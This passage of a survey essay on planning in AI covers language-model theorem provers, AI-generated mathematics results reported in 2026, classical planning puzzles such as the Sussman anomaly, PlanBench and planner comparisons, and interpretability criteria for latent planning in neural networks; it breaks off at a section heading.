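In the other approach, the language model writes an entire Lean proof, which Lean then accepts or rejects. This still takes one forward pass per token, often thousands in total, but no outside program intervenes between tactics. Draft-Sketch-Prove (2023) falls between the two approaches. A model first writes a high-level sketch, and another prover fills in the gaps. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) counts it among the forerunners of methods that break a proof into intermediate steps.

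DeepSeek used proof sketches to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025. A large general model outlined a proof in ordinary language and wrote a Lean skeleton, with the placeholder "sorry" standing in for the proof of each intermediate claim. A smaller model proved the claims one by one. DeepSeek then assembled these into complete proofs, combined them with the outlines and trained the final model on both. Reinforcement learning then rewarded proofs that Lean accepted. The final model reasons in text and then writes the whole proof in a single pass. DeepSeek reported that the model solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% within 8,192.

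ByteDance's Seed-Prover, also from 2025, writes lemmas, smaller results that help prove a larger one, before the main proof. Any lemma Lean accepts remains available even if the rest of the attempt fails. The system revises its proofs using Lean's error messages and its earlier lemmas. ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover and a separate geometry system together proved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad.

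Newer systems combine whole-proof generation with search over complete drafts. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), the prover can start a new proof or repair a failed one. New proofs widen the search tree and repairs deepen it. A simple version balances the two by picking its starting point at random from the original problem and all failed attempts. *OpenProver* (2026) first looks for a proof in ordinary language, then translates it into Lean and repairs the errors. If an error reveals a flaw in the original argument, the system can fix the argument instead.

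The size of a search step has become a design choice. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that a step can be anything from a single tactic to an entire sketch. It proposes using one language model to reason about which direction to pursue and another to carry it out. The first model would choose a method, which earlier provers could do only indirectly, by scoring individual states.

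### Where the search takes place

If a model that writes whole proofs matched tree search at equal compute, it might still be searching, either by trying out alternatives in its written reasoning or by comparing them in its hidden activations. Or it might not need to search, because training on enough proofs had taught it which step usually works. It would then be an amortised policy, like MuZero's policy network when it plays without searching.

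The available comparisons only partly test this. In 2024, DeepSeek ran both methods with the same model, Prover-V1.5. Sampling whole proofs independently solved 60.2% of the miniF2F test problems, and adding tree search raised the best score to 63.5%. The higher score also used more samples, so the difference probably overstates the advantage of tree search. Such a small gain suggests that most of these problems did not require a search between tactics, at least with so many attempts.

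*Lean-STaR* (2024) comes closer to comparing methods at equal compute. Its model writes an informal thought before each tactic, and the experiments give roughly the same GPU time to best-first search, the method from GPT-f, and to running many attempts in parallel. Best-first search performed poorly with the written thoughts. One plausible reason is that the probability of an English sentence is a poor predictor of whether the next tactic will work. But both methods generate proofs step by step, so the result doesn't show how a whole-proof model would compare.

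Step-by-step provers and whole-proof models are hard to compare partly because their budgets are counted in different units, as *MathAdv* (2026) explains. A step-by-step prover's budget is the number of runs multiplied by the tactics sampled per step and the rounds of search. InternLM2.5-Step-Prover, for example, gets 1 × 32 × 100 = 3,200 tactics per problem, while several whole-proof models get 128 complete proofs. If a typical proof had 25 tactics, these budgets would contain the same number of tactics, but the amount of computation could still differ considerably because models vary in size and in how much they write before the proof. For commercial agents, *MathAdv* can only limit the time or the number of steps. Aristotle gets up to 30 minutes per problem, and outsiders cannot see its internal computation.

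Repeated sampling is also a search, in which each candidate is an entire proof. A system might write 8,192 proofs and keep one that Lean accepts. Going from 32 attempts to 8,192, a 256-fold increase, raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success rate by 6.5 percentage points, so most of its success did not depend on very large numbers of attempts. Either the model worked through the alternatives before writing the proof, or it had already learned a suitable approach.

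The 2025 Olympiad provided a clearer sign that search can move out of the surrounding program. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool. According to OpenAI, it reasoned for hours. AlphaProof had solved four problems a year earlier, but the two results are only loosely comparable because OpenAI published neither the compute nor the design, and there are hints that several agents may have worked together. Still, a system evidently did without a formal proof tree what had recently seemed to require one. It could have tried and discarded many approaches in its hours of written reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the search took place in hidden activations.

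### What exact rules make easier

In proof search, a planner can check a finished proof exactly and return to any earlier state using only computation. *LeanTree*, for example, lets a program resume from any intermediate proof state. Most real agents lack these advantages. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may be unable to restore it.

A prover also doesn't have to account for chance, since a tactic always has the same effect on the same proof state. Green's method can fail to produce a usable plan when the starting state is uncertain. Suppose a robot knows that a parcel is in room 1 or room 2. A theorem prover can show that there is a situation in which the robot has the parcel, because going to room 1 works in the first case and going to room 2 works in the second. But the proof doesn't specify which room to go to, so the robot needs a plan that includes checking where the parcel is.

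A proof also guarantees that a plan will work only if the axioms describe the world correctly. If someone had glued C to A, Green's proof about the blocks would still be valid, but the plan would fail at the first move. Success at theorem proving is therefore good evidence that a system can find long chains of valid steps, but much weaker evidence that it could run a warehouse. Mathematics has a similar problem. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement matches what they meant.

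### The mathematical results of 2026

Such checks became urgent in 2026, when language models began producing research mathematics faster than experts could read it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published in February, presents attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledges that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August OpenAI was supplying Lean proofs. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results by an internal version of Astra on problems including sphere packing and the long-standing question of whether "non-sofic" groups exist. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, at an earlier model's prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. But a Lean proof can't show whether an idea is new, and experts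 told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The proof concludes that a smooth flow obeying the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean version of the proof. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the agents took about 88 hours to find the result and another 17 to formalise and check it.

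Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that some estimates in the paper are stronger than those in the Lean code. One lemma in the paper states a bound on m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. So the Lean proof can be correct even if a step in the paper is wrong.

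Bastounis and colleagues give a school-level example of how this can happen. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, so anyone who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have concluded that the original argument was fine. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof is incorrect. Hansen believes that the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

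The largest release followed on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, selected after OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results used computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

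Lean has checked only some of this work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formalisation. The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. OpenAI has warned that results without a formalisation could contain further problems. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted stresses that its participation was not a validation, although some coverage said the group had confirmed the results.

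How the model found these proofs matters more for planning than how many it found. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, whereas it had used a large swarm of agents for Navier–Stokes. If so, no outside program organised the search, and any searching happened within the model's own reasoning. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, regards the claim as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results. OpenAI released summaries of the reasoning for only ten of the families and did not publish the prompts.

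Later that month OpenAI claimed three more results and released proofs of two. One of these extends the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to rotate a thin needle, to every dimension. The third result concerns the Yang–Mills problem from physics, another of the Clay Institute's problems. OpenAI is withholding that 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it.

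Verification has gone furthest for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026) checked it himself and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker accepted the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the formal statement. Five days later, a group that included Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. A separate Navier–Stokes result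 that Alpöge announced on the same day is less secure because it depends on a numerical certificate that he and his co-author have not released.

Alpöge's account of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, summarised in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, suggests that he and Claude shared the planning. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he admits he can't yet fully explain. Mathematicians are now trying to recover the method from the code. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to a central inequality and that inequality to thirteen further claims. The guide does not yet prove any of these claims outright in terms a human reader could follow.

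## Planning as problem solving: working out a method before carrying it out

Someone solving a puzzle on paper thinks about how to approach it, settles on a method and then carries it out, usually without an environment that reacts to each step or a program like Lean that checks it. The mathematician George Polya described this process in *How to Solve It* (1945), which divides it into understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying out the plan and looking back at the result.

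In one of his examples, a student has to find the distance between opposite corners of a box from its length, width and height. The student knows no formula for this but remembers an easier problem, finding the diagonal of a rectangle, which Pythagoras's theorem solves. The diagonal of the box's floor and the height of the box are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and the distance the student wants is the longest side. Before calculating anything, the student therefore has a complete plan, which is to apply the theorem to the floor and then to this triangle. If the box measures 3 by 4 by 12, the first calculation gives 5 and the second gives 13.

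Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave a more mechanical account. In their terms, a solver searches a problem space, which consists of the states the solver can consider and the operators that turn one state into another. The General Problem Solver, which they developed with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s, searched by means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick out a difference.
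2. Find an operator that reduces this difference.
3. If something prevents the operator from being used, make removing that obstacle the new goal and start again.

Newell and Simon illustrate means-ends analysis, the method used by the General Problem Solver, with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car has a dead battery, so the parent contacts a repair shop to get a new one. The program could also leave out some details of a problem, solve the simpler version, and use that solution as an outline for solving the full problem.

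Planning is less strict in problem solving than in control or proof. A solver who tries a bad idea in their head loses only some time, because nothing in the world has changed. The plan can be a sketch with most of the steps missing, such as "try it with two disks first", and no one has to show in advance that it will work. It may come from a drawing or a resemblance to an earlier problem.

### Subgoals that interfere with each other

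A solver using means-ends analysis tends to deal with one difference at a time. A puzzle called the Sussman anomaly shows how this can go wrong. It is named after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER ran into it in the early 1970s. The blocks start as in the example of Green's planner, with C on A, and A and B on the table. This time the goal has two parts, A on B and B on C.

Suppose the solver begins with the subgoal of putting A on B. It moves C to the table and puts A on B. To put B on C, it now has to move B, but A is on top of it, and taking A off undoes the subgoal it has just achieved.

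Starting by putting B on C is no better. Both blocks are clear, so this takes one move, but C is still on top of A. To free A, the solver has to take B off C again.

A solver that kept repairing whichever subgoal it had broken would finish after five moves if it began with A on B, and after seven if it began with B on C. The best plan takes three:

1. Move C to the table.
2. Put B on C.
3. Put A on B.

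The first move works toward A on B by freeing A, the second puts B on C, and the third puts A on B. A solver that completes one subgoal before planning the other cannot find this plan in either order, because the plan interleaves their steps. Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH (1975) handled such cases by leaving the order of steps open until a conflict forced a choice. One of his examples was painting a ceiling and a ladder. Each task is easy to plan alone, but the ceiling has to be painted first because the painter can't stand on a ladder with wet paint.

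### PDDL and PlanBench

A sketch of a plan is hard to grade, so researchers who test language models mostly use problems that require every step and allow a program to check the result. They write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A PDDL problem normally has two files. The domain file lists the relations that can hold between objects and the actions that change them, with each action's preconditions and effects. The task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The main part of a task file for the Sussman anomaly might be:

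```
(:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
       (clear B) (clear C) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

This domain is called Blocksworld. In its usual version, lifting a block and setting it down are separate actions, so the three-move plan has six steps. A validator such as VAL applies the steps in order and checks that each action's preconditions hold and that the final state satisfies the goal.

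PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published in 2023, presents problems like this in ordinary English. The model gets a description of a set of blocks and the moves the player may make, and has to write a plan. By late 2024 PlanBench had become the most widely used test of planning in language models, according to *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024).

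PlanBench also includes a "Mystery" version of Blocksworld that keeps the rules but gives the actions and relations misleading names. Unstacking a block becomes "feast", picking one up becomes "attack", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. A conventional planner performs just as well because it treats names as arbitrary symbols. The renaming was meant to separate planning from recall. It removes the words that could help a model recall block-puzzle solutions from its training text, but keeps the preconditions and effects a model needs to work out a plan.

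*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam, Guan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early results, which were poor. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal, and GPT-4 did even worse when the experimenters changed the names in the planning problems.

Scores rose sharply in September 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that its preview version solved about 98% of PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems and about 53% of the Mystery ones, but only about 24% of larger Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. Long written reasoning evidently helped, but o1 still did worse when the names were unfamiliar or the plans were long.

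### Kambhampati's case against planning by language models

Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argues that a solver needs knowledge of the domain, such as what actions are possible and what people usually do. He says it must also be able to assemble that knowledge into a plan that works when its parts interact, as they do in the Sussman anomaly. In his view, language models are good sources of knowledge but cannot assemble it into such a plan by themselves.

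Kambhampati thinks many claims that language models can plan confuse a sensible-looking plan with one that can be executed. A language model can write a sensible wedding plan, which looks complete because nobody executes it as written. If the photographer and the caterer need the same room, the people involved notice and fix it. Kambhampati and his colleagues found that models guessed executable plans more often when the experimenters relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with each other. They concluded that the models were more likely doing "approximate retrieval" of plans than actual planning. Kambhampati also bases an argument on the constant time a model takes to produce each token.

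Having a model check its own plan and fix the mistakes may not improve the plan. Valmeekam and colleagues describe a test of this on graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers over several rounds, the results got worse, because it sometimes produced a correct colouring, failed to recognise it as correct and replaced it with a wrong one.

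In Kambhampati's proposal, LLM-Modulo, the language model suggests a plan and external programs called critics check it. One critic might check that every action is possible, and another that the plan stays within a budget. If they find a fault, the model receives their criticism and tries again. The model can also help people write down the rules of the domain or translate a plan into a form the critics can read. Provers that combine a language model with Lean divide the work similarly.

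Any guarantee in LLM-Modulo comes from its critics, which someone has to build. That is easy for block puzzles and very hard for planning a wedding, so LLM-Modulo is most useful on problems that a conventional planner could often solve too.

Huang and colleagues tested whether more training could replace the missing ability. They trained a language model on 4,000 problems per domain, with plans of 3 to 16 actions, then tested it on longer problems of 17 to 32 actions, unfamiliar domains and domains with misleading names. It did badly, which supports Kambhampati's interpretation. But Huang and colleagues criticised the pessimists for counting only fully correct plans. When the model wrote out intermediate information, such as each action's preconditions and effects, more of its plans were executable (every action was possible when its turn came), but the proportion that reached the goal did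 not improve. Reinforcement learning improved both measures, raising the share of correct plans on the longer problems by 7%.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Reasoning models had become common by June 2025, when a team at Apple published a widely reported critique of them. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually:

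- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping forwards, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
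- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although most were far from using up their token budget. Giving the models the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help, even though they then only had to follow instructions.

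The best-known reply to Apple's paper was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Kellogg (2025) reports in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* that Lawsen meant it as satire. Some of its criticisms were still sound. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Apple had included such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues kept only the cases with fewer than six pairs in a revised version of Apple's paper. The main result for the puzzle still held, because most models had already failed at three pairs.

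Lawsen also argued that the models ran into output length limits. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need around 41,000 tokens, while 13 need around 82,000, more than the 64,000 available to Claude. Apple has since dropped the cases with more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at that size. Lawsen suggested that models stop early to keep their answers short, and cited one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early would produce an incomplete list of correct moves, but Apple found incorrect moves, typically around move 40 of 255 for eight disks.

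In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, because they tended to move disks back and forth without making progress.

Their River Crossing results show that a puzzle's size can be a poor guide to its difficulty. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four. A simple method works here, in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others over one pair at a time. Everyone is always with their own agent, so the solver never has to look ahead. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. Few sequences of crossings are safe in those cases, and a careless early choice can ruin the rest of the solution.

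Polya's distinction between devising a plan and carrying it out helps explain the Tower of Hanoi results. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for precise figures. Listing the moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. The models had a method, which they may well have memorized from textbooks, but they failed to apply it hundreds of times without a mistake. This also explains why they did no better when Apple gave them the algorithm. River Crossing with three pairs is better evidence of a weakness in planning, because the solution is short and the difficulty is in finding it.

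### Frontier models against dedicated planners

Within months, newer models were producing much longer correct plans. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The problems were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks to stack, 470 lift passengers to deliver or 78 boxes to push around a warehouse. For each problem, a model received the PDDL files and two example plans from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its answer.

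The researchers compared the models with LAMA, a strong conventional planner, which had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. They also replaced every name with a random string, which removes even the misleading associations of Mystery Blocksworld. In 2026 Corrêa and colleagues revised the study, adding newer models and a stronger planner, Scorpion Maidu, and changed its title to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The numbers of problems solved, out of 360, were:

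| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both planners on the original problems and came within three problems of Scorpion Maidu on the renamed ones, so the claim that language models can almost never produce working plans by themselves is out of date. Anyone who relies on a language model's plans still needs a verifier, however, because the model can return an invalid plan, whereas a conventional planner returns only valid ones.

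GPT-5 tied with LAMA overall, but their results differed widely between domains. GPT-5 solved 83 of the 90 problems in two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where LAMA solved only 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 and GPT-5 solved 122. In Rovers, for example, which involves coordinating vehicles, LAMA solved 34 problems and GPT-5 solved 14. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor to a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner breaks after tightening one nut. A person quickly sees that the worker should pick up every spanner on the way. LAMA estimates its distance from the goal partly by ignoring anything that actions make false, so a used spanner still counts as usable and one seems to be enough. By the time the search reveals the mistake, the worker can't go back. Finding the right method early matters more in Spanner than fast search, and all three language models in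 the original study beat LAMA there.

The models also need much more memory. DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more of graphics memory to run, while LAMA was limited to about 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

A high score on these problems does not imply skill at control. The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, where the model has no equivalent of a PDDL file stating the rules and the goal.

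Some planning researchers now think that asking a language model for a plan is the wrong approach, even if it often works. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues object that the model solves each problem separately and reuses none of the work. They would rather have it write a planner that people can test once and then run with little compute on a whole family of problems. The model might write the functions that a search program needs, translate an informal description into PDDL, or write a general strategy as code. In one recent version of the last approach, the model describes its strategy in pseudocode and traces it through sample problems to find mistakes before writing the program. This is close to Polya's advice, except that a computer carries out the plan.

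### How a model might have found its plan

A long, valid plan for a newly generated problem is unlikely to be a memorised answer. The exact problem almost certainly never appeared in the training text, and a plan of 500 steps fails if a single step is impossible. The model must have some procedure that applies to new cases, which rules out simple versions of the retrieval explanation.

However, the procedure need not involve comparing alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues mention an easy method that solves any Blocksworld problem, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. In the Sussman anomaly, this means moving C to the table, putting B on C and putting A on B. A solver following this rule would produce that plan, which is the best one, without detecting that the subgoals interfere. A model that had learned the rule in training would be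 using an amortised policy. It could solve any number of new Blocksworld problems, and its failures on the largest ones could come from losing track of blocks during a long plan.

Random names prevent a model from matching on words, but it can still recognise a domain from the structure of its rules. Corrêa and colleagues found that the model identified four of their eight domains this way. A model that recognises Blocksworld, for example, can use what it has learned about Blocksworld. A lower score after renaming shows that a model relied on meaningful names, but it does not necessarily show that the model cannot plan. People rely on meaningful names too, and most would find a puzzle about feasting and craving harder than one about blocks.

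Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research from the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did well on carefully designed visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected to treating model reasoning as either real thinking or memorisation. The Decoder reports that he believes both human and machine reasoning fall somewhere in between. For example, a student who applies a textbook method to a new problem is partly remembering and partly working something out.

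Better-chosen problems could narrow the possibilities. Researchers could ask for the shortest Blocksworld plan. The easy rule would not be enough to find it, because finding the shortest plan is NP-hard and requires attention to how the subgoals interact. Researchers could also invent domains after a model's training ended, with rules for which no simple strategy works.

Even success on those problems would not show whether a model searched in its hidden activations or in its written reasoning, and the same is true of OpenAI's Olympiad result. All the language models in the table write long chains of thought before they answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote much more when the names were random.

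## What would count as planning inside a network

Control, proof construction and problem solving all involve choosing steps that lead to a goal. They differ in what the planner starts with, what it has to find and what happens if it makes a mistake.

| | Control | Proof construction | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is given | The current state, with a model of what actions do or a chance to learn one | Premises, rules of inference and a statement to prove | A question or goal, often without a method |
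| What the planner must find | An action to take now, or a policy | A chain of valid steps that ends in the statement | A method, and then its steps |
| Who or what checks it | The environment, by how it responds | A proof checker such as Lean | The solver, a validator such as VAL, or nobody |
| Cost of a wrong step | Possibly permanent damage | Computing time, since the prover can go back | Time, until someone carries out the plan |
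| Language-model counterpart | An agent that predicts what a command will do before issuing it | A prover that proposes tactics or writes whole proofs | A model that outlines an approach in its chain of thought and then follows it |

Some language-model agents already weigh the future explicitly before acting. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes a model that writes a short forecast of where its current plan will lead and an estimate of how likely the plan is to succeed. The agent in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) compares several possible futures before it moves. In the game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so a bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable long before the player notices. Comparing futures raised the agent's success rate on Sokoban puzzles from 22% to 60% with two boxes and from 39% to 48% with three.

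Written plans can contain the same kind of mistake. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark that executes plans in a simulated world, found an average of 0.55 irreversible failures per plan written by GPT-5.4. Prompting the model to check for such problems before it wrote a plan reduced both these failures and those that appeared only at a later step.

Anyone can read a written forecast. Internal planning, which papers also call latent or implicit planning, happens in hidden activations, so researchers need criteria for recognising it. Here are five, roughly from weakest to strongest:

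1. **Readable future information:** the activations contain information about something the model will write later.
2. **Forward planning:** a representation of a later word or goal causes the model to produce it.
3. **Backward planning:** the model uses that representation to choose the words before the goal so that they lead up to it.
4. **Alternatives:** the network represents more than one course it could take.
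5. **Evaluation and choice:** the network estimates how the alternatives would turn out, and these estimates determine which one it follows.

### From readable information to backward planning

Researchers look for readable information by training a small classifier, called a probe, on hidden activations. Suppose a model has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright". If a probe can predict from the activations at the line break that the next line will end in "night", the activations contain information about future text. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) call this a planning-compatible representation if the probe does much better at that position than at others.

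The model may not use this information. Attention may have copied traces of "fright" to the line break, and a probe can learn that "night" often follows. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. At 6, a probe could probably predict the 12 three steps later, but the model only has to add two each time, so it doesn't need to plan for 12.

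An intervention can show whether the information affects what the model writes. Ma and Rui replace the activations at one position with those from a run on a line with a different rhyme. If the model then tends to write the other rhyme, they call that position a causally active planning site. In the counting example, removing the information the probe read about 12 should not change the output as long as the 6 stays intact, because the model would still reach 12 through 8 and 10.

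Hanna and Ameisen use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" to show why forward planning may not be enough. A model might represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning. But a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital of Texas, so the representation probably didn't affect the choice of "is".

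Suppose a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it needs some information about the noun that will follow. If a representation of "accountant" causes it to write "an", the model has planned backward from the noun to the article.

### Three definitions of internal planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two causal conditions. Given an input of n tokens, the model must have a representation of a token or concept that causes it to write that token or concept at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. The same representation must also cause the model to write a context that "licenses" the goal, as "an" does for "accountant".

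In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) define forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of the goal tokens, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They call planning *successful* when the representations help cause the goal tokens and the intermediate tokens make the goal more likely. Under these definitions, a plan can fail, such as when a model aims for a rhyme but writes a line that can't naturally end with it.

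Maar and colleagues test whether a line leads up to its rhyme by removing the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. If the model still tends to produce the right rhyme from the remaining words, the line was leading up to it.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, work with features, directions in a network's activations that ideally each stand for one concept. A feature counts as evidence of planning if it meets two conditions:

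- **Future-token encoding:** the later token is among those the feature most strongly promotes.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one other token before the goal, and removes the goal from the output.

Nainani and colleagues classify a feature as improvisation if it promotes the goal but has an effect only immediately before the model writes the goal. They label a feature "neither" if it promotes no future token, and "can't say" if the goal word already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature makes the model write nonsense. They don't claim that the definition is complete.

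The same model can count as planning under one of these definitions but not under another. Suppose a model selects the sound "-ight" by the end of the first line but selects between "night" and "light" only just before it produces the word. Maar and colleagues could count this as forward planning because the sound is a property of the goal word. Nainani and colleagues look for a particular token, so they would probably call it improvisation.

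The definitions also treat the words in between differently. Hanna and Ameisen require those words to suit the goal, and Maar and colleagues require this for successful planning. Nainani and colleagues only require the words to change, which could also happen because the intervention disturbed the topic of the sentence. But their definition is stricter in another way. Read literally, it excludes "an accountant", because there is no token between "an" and the goal that could change.

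### Considering and evaluating alternatives

A model can meet any of these definitions without considering a second option. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard closer to planning as control. It defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent doesn't need a separate world model, because the definition allows any method of prediction. Avoiding or improving bad plans is evidence that an agent evaluates them.

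The alternatives that matter for planning lie further ahead than the next token. Alternatives for the next token are trivial, since the network always assigns probabilities to thousands of tokens. For example, a model that has to rhyme with "grab it" could end the line with "rabbit" or "habit". Even if it represents both at the start of the line, it may follow whichever is more active, without estimating how good a line either would make. An experimenter could check by changing only the network's estimate of one option's value and seeing whether its choice changes, which would be an internal version of the revaluation test.

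In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish a plan from a search algorithm. A plan is a sequence of actions the agent intends to take, while a search algorithm considers many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Their probes and interventions showed that a Sokoban network had plans that caused its actions, but the researchers could not find several plans represented at once or anything that would decide between them. That does not rule out search, because a network could consider one plan at a time and replace it when it finds a flaw.

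*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) measures planning by an agent's behaviour, regardless of the mechanism behind it. The signs include whether the agent copes with new puzzles after training on few examples and whether it solves more of them when given extra time to compute. These signs are useful, but Bush and colleagues point out that mechanisms other than planning might also produce them.

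### Hard cases

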